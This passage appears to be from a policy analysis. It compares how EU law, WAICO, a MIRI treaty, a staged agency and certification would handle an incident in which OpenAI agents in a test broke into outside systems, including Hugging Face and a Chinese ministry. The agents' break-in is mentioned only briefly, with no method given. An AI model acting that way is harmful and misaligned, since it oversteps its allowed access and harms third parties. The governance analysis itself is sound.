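| | Who learns of the break-in | Who may demand access | Who can order a change | Who can block the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU law | AI Office, from OpenAI | Commission | Commission, if the Act covers the test | EU courts |
| WAICO | Nobody by right | Nobody | Nobody | No order to block |
| MIRI treaty | Technical body, if the agents were in a monitored training run | Technical body | Technical body | United States or China |
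| Staged agency | American regulator, then its partners if it tells them | American regulator | American regulator | United States |
| Certification | American regulator | American regulator | American regulator | United States |

Under every design except EU law, the US government could have prevented an order to OpenAI or would never have faced one. The Commission can act without the US government only because OpenAI wants to sell in Europe. The staged agency and the certification scheme also use access to markets or chips as leverage, but they would withhold it from countries, and cutting off the United States would hurt the others more than cutting off any other country.

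The outcome would be somewhat different if the agents belonged to a Chinese developer. If the company offered its model in the EU, the Commission could question it but would struggle to withdraw a model that people had already downloaded. At WAICO, China could not veto a discussion of the case, and a critical vote by countries it courts as partners would embarrass it more than a critical vote by Western countries. But WAICO still could not send anyone to examine the model.

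Under the MIRI treaty the two governments would swap roles, so Beijing could veto a pause and an American inspector could refuse the company's next run. The staged agency would have few threats left, since the United States and its allies already restrict exports of their best chips to China. Certification would have more effect on China than on the United States, because importers could switch from Chinese models to American ones, at a higher price.

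The incident channel agreed in September is the only one of these arrangements that both governments have accepted. If it had existed in July, Washington could have told Beijing that the agents were an accident. The call would not have helped Hugging Face, but a Chinese ministry under attack from the same agents might have held off retaliating.
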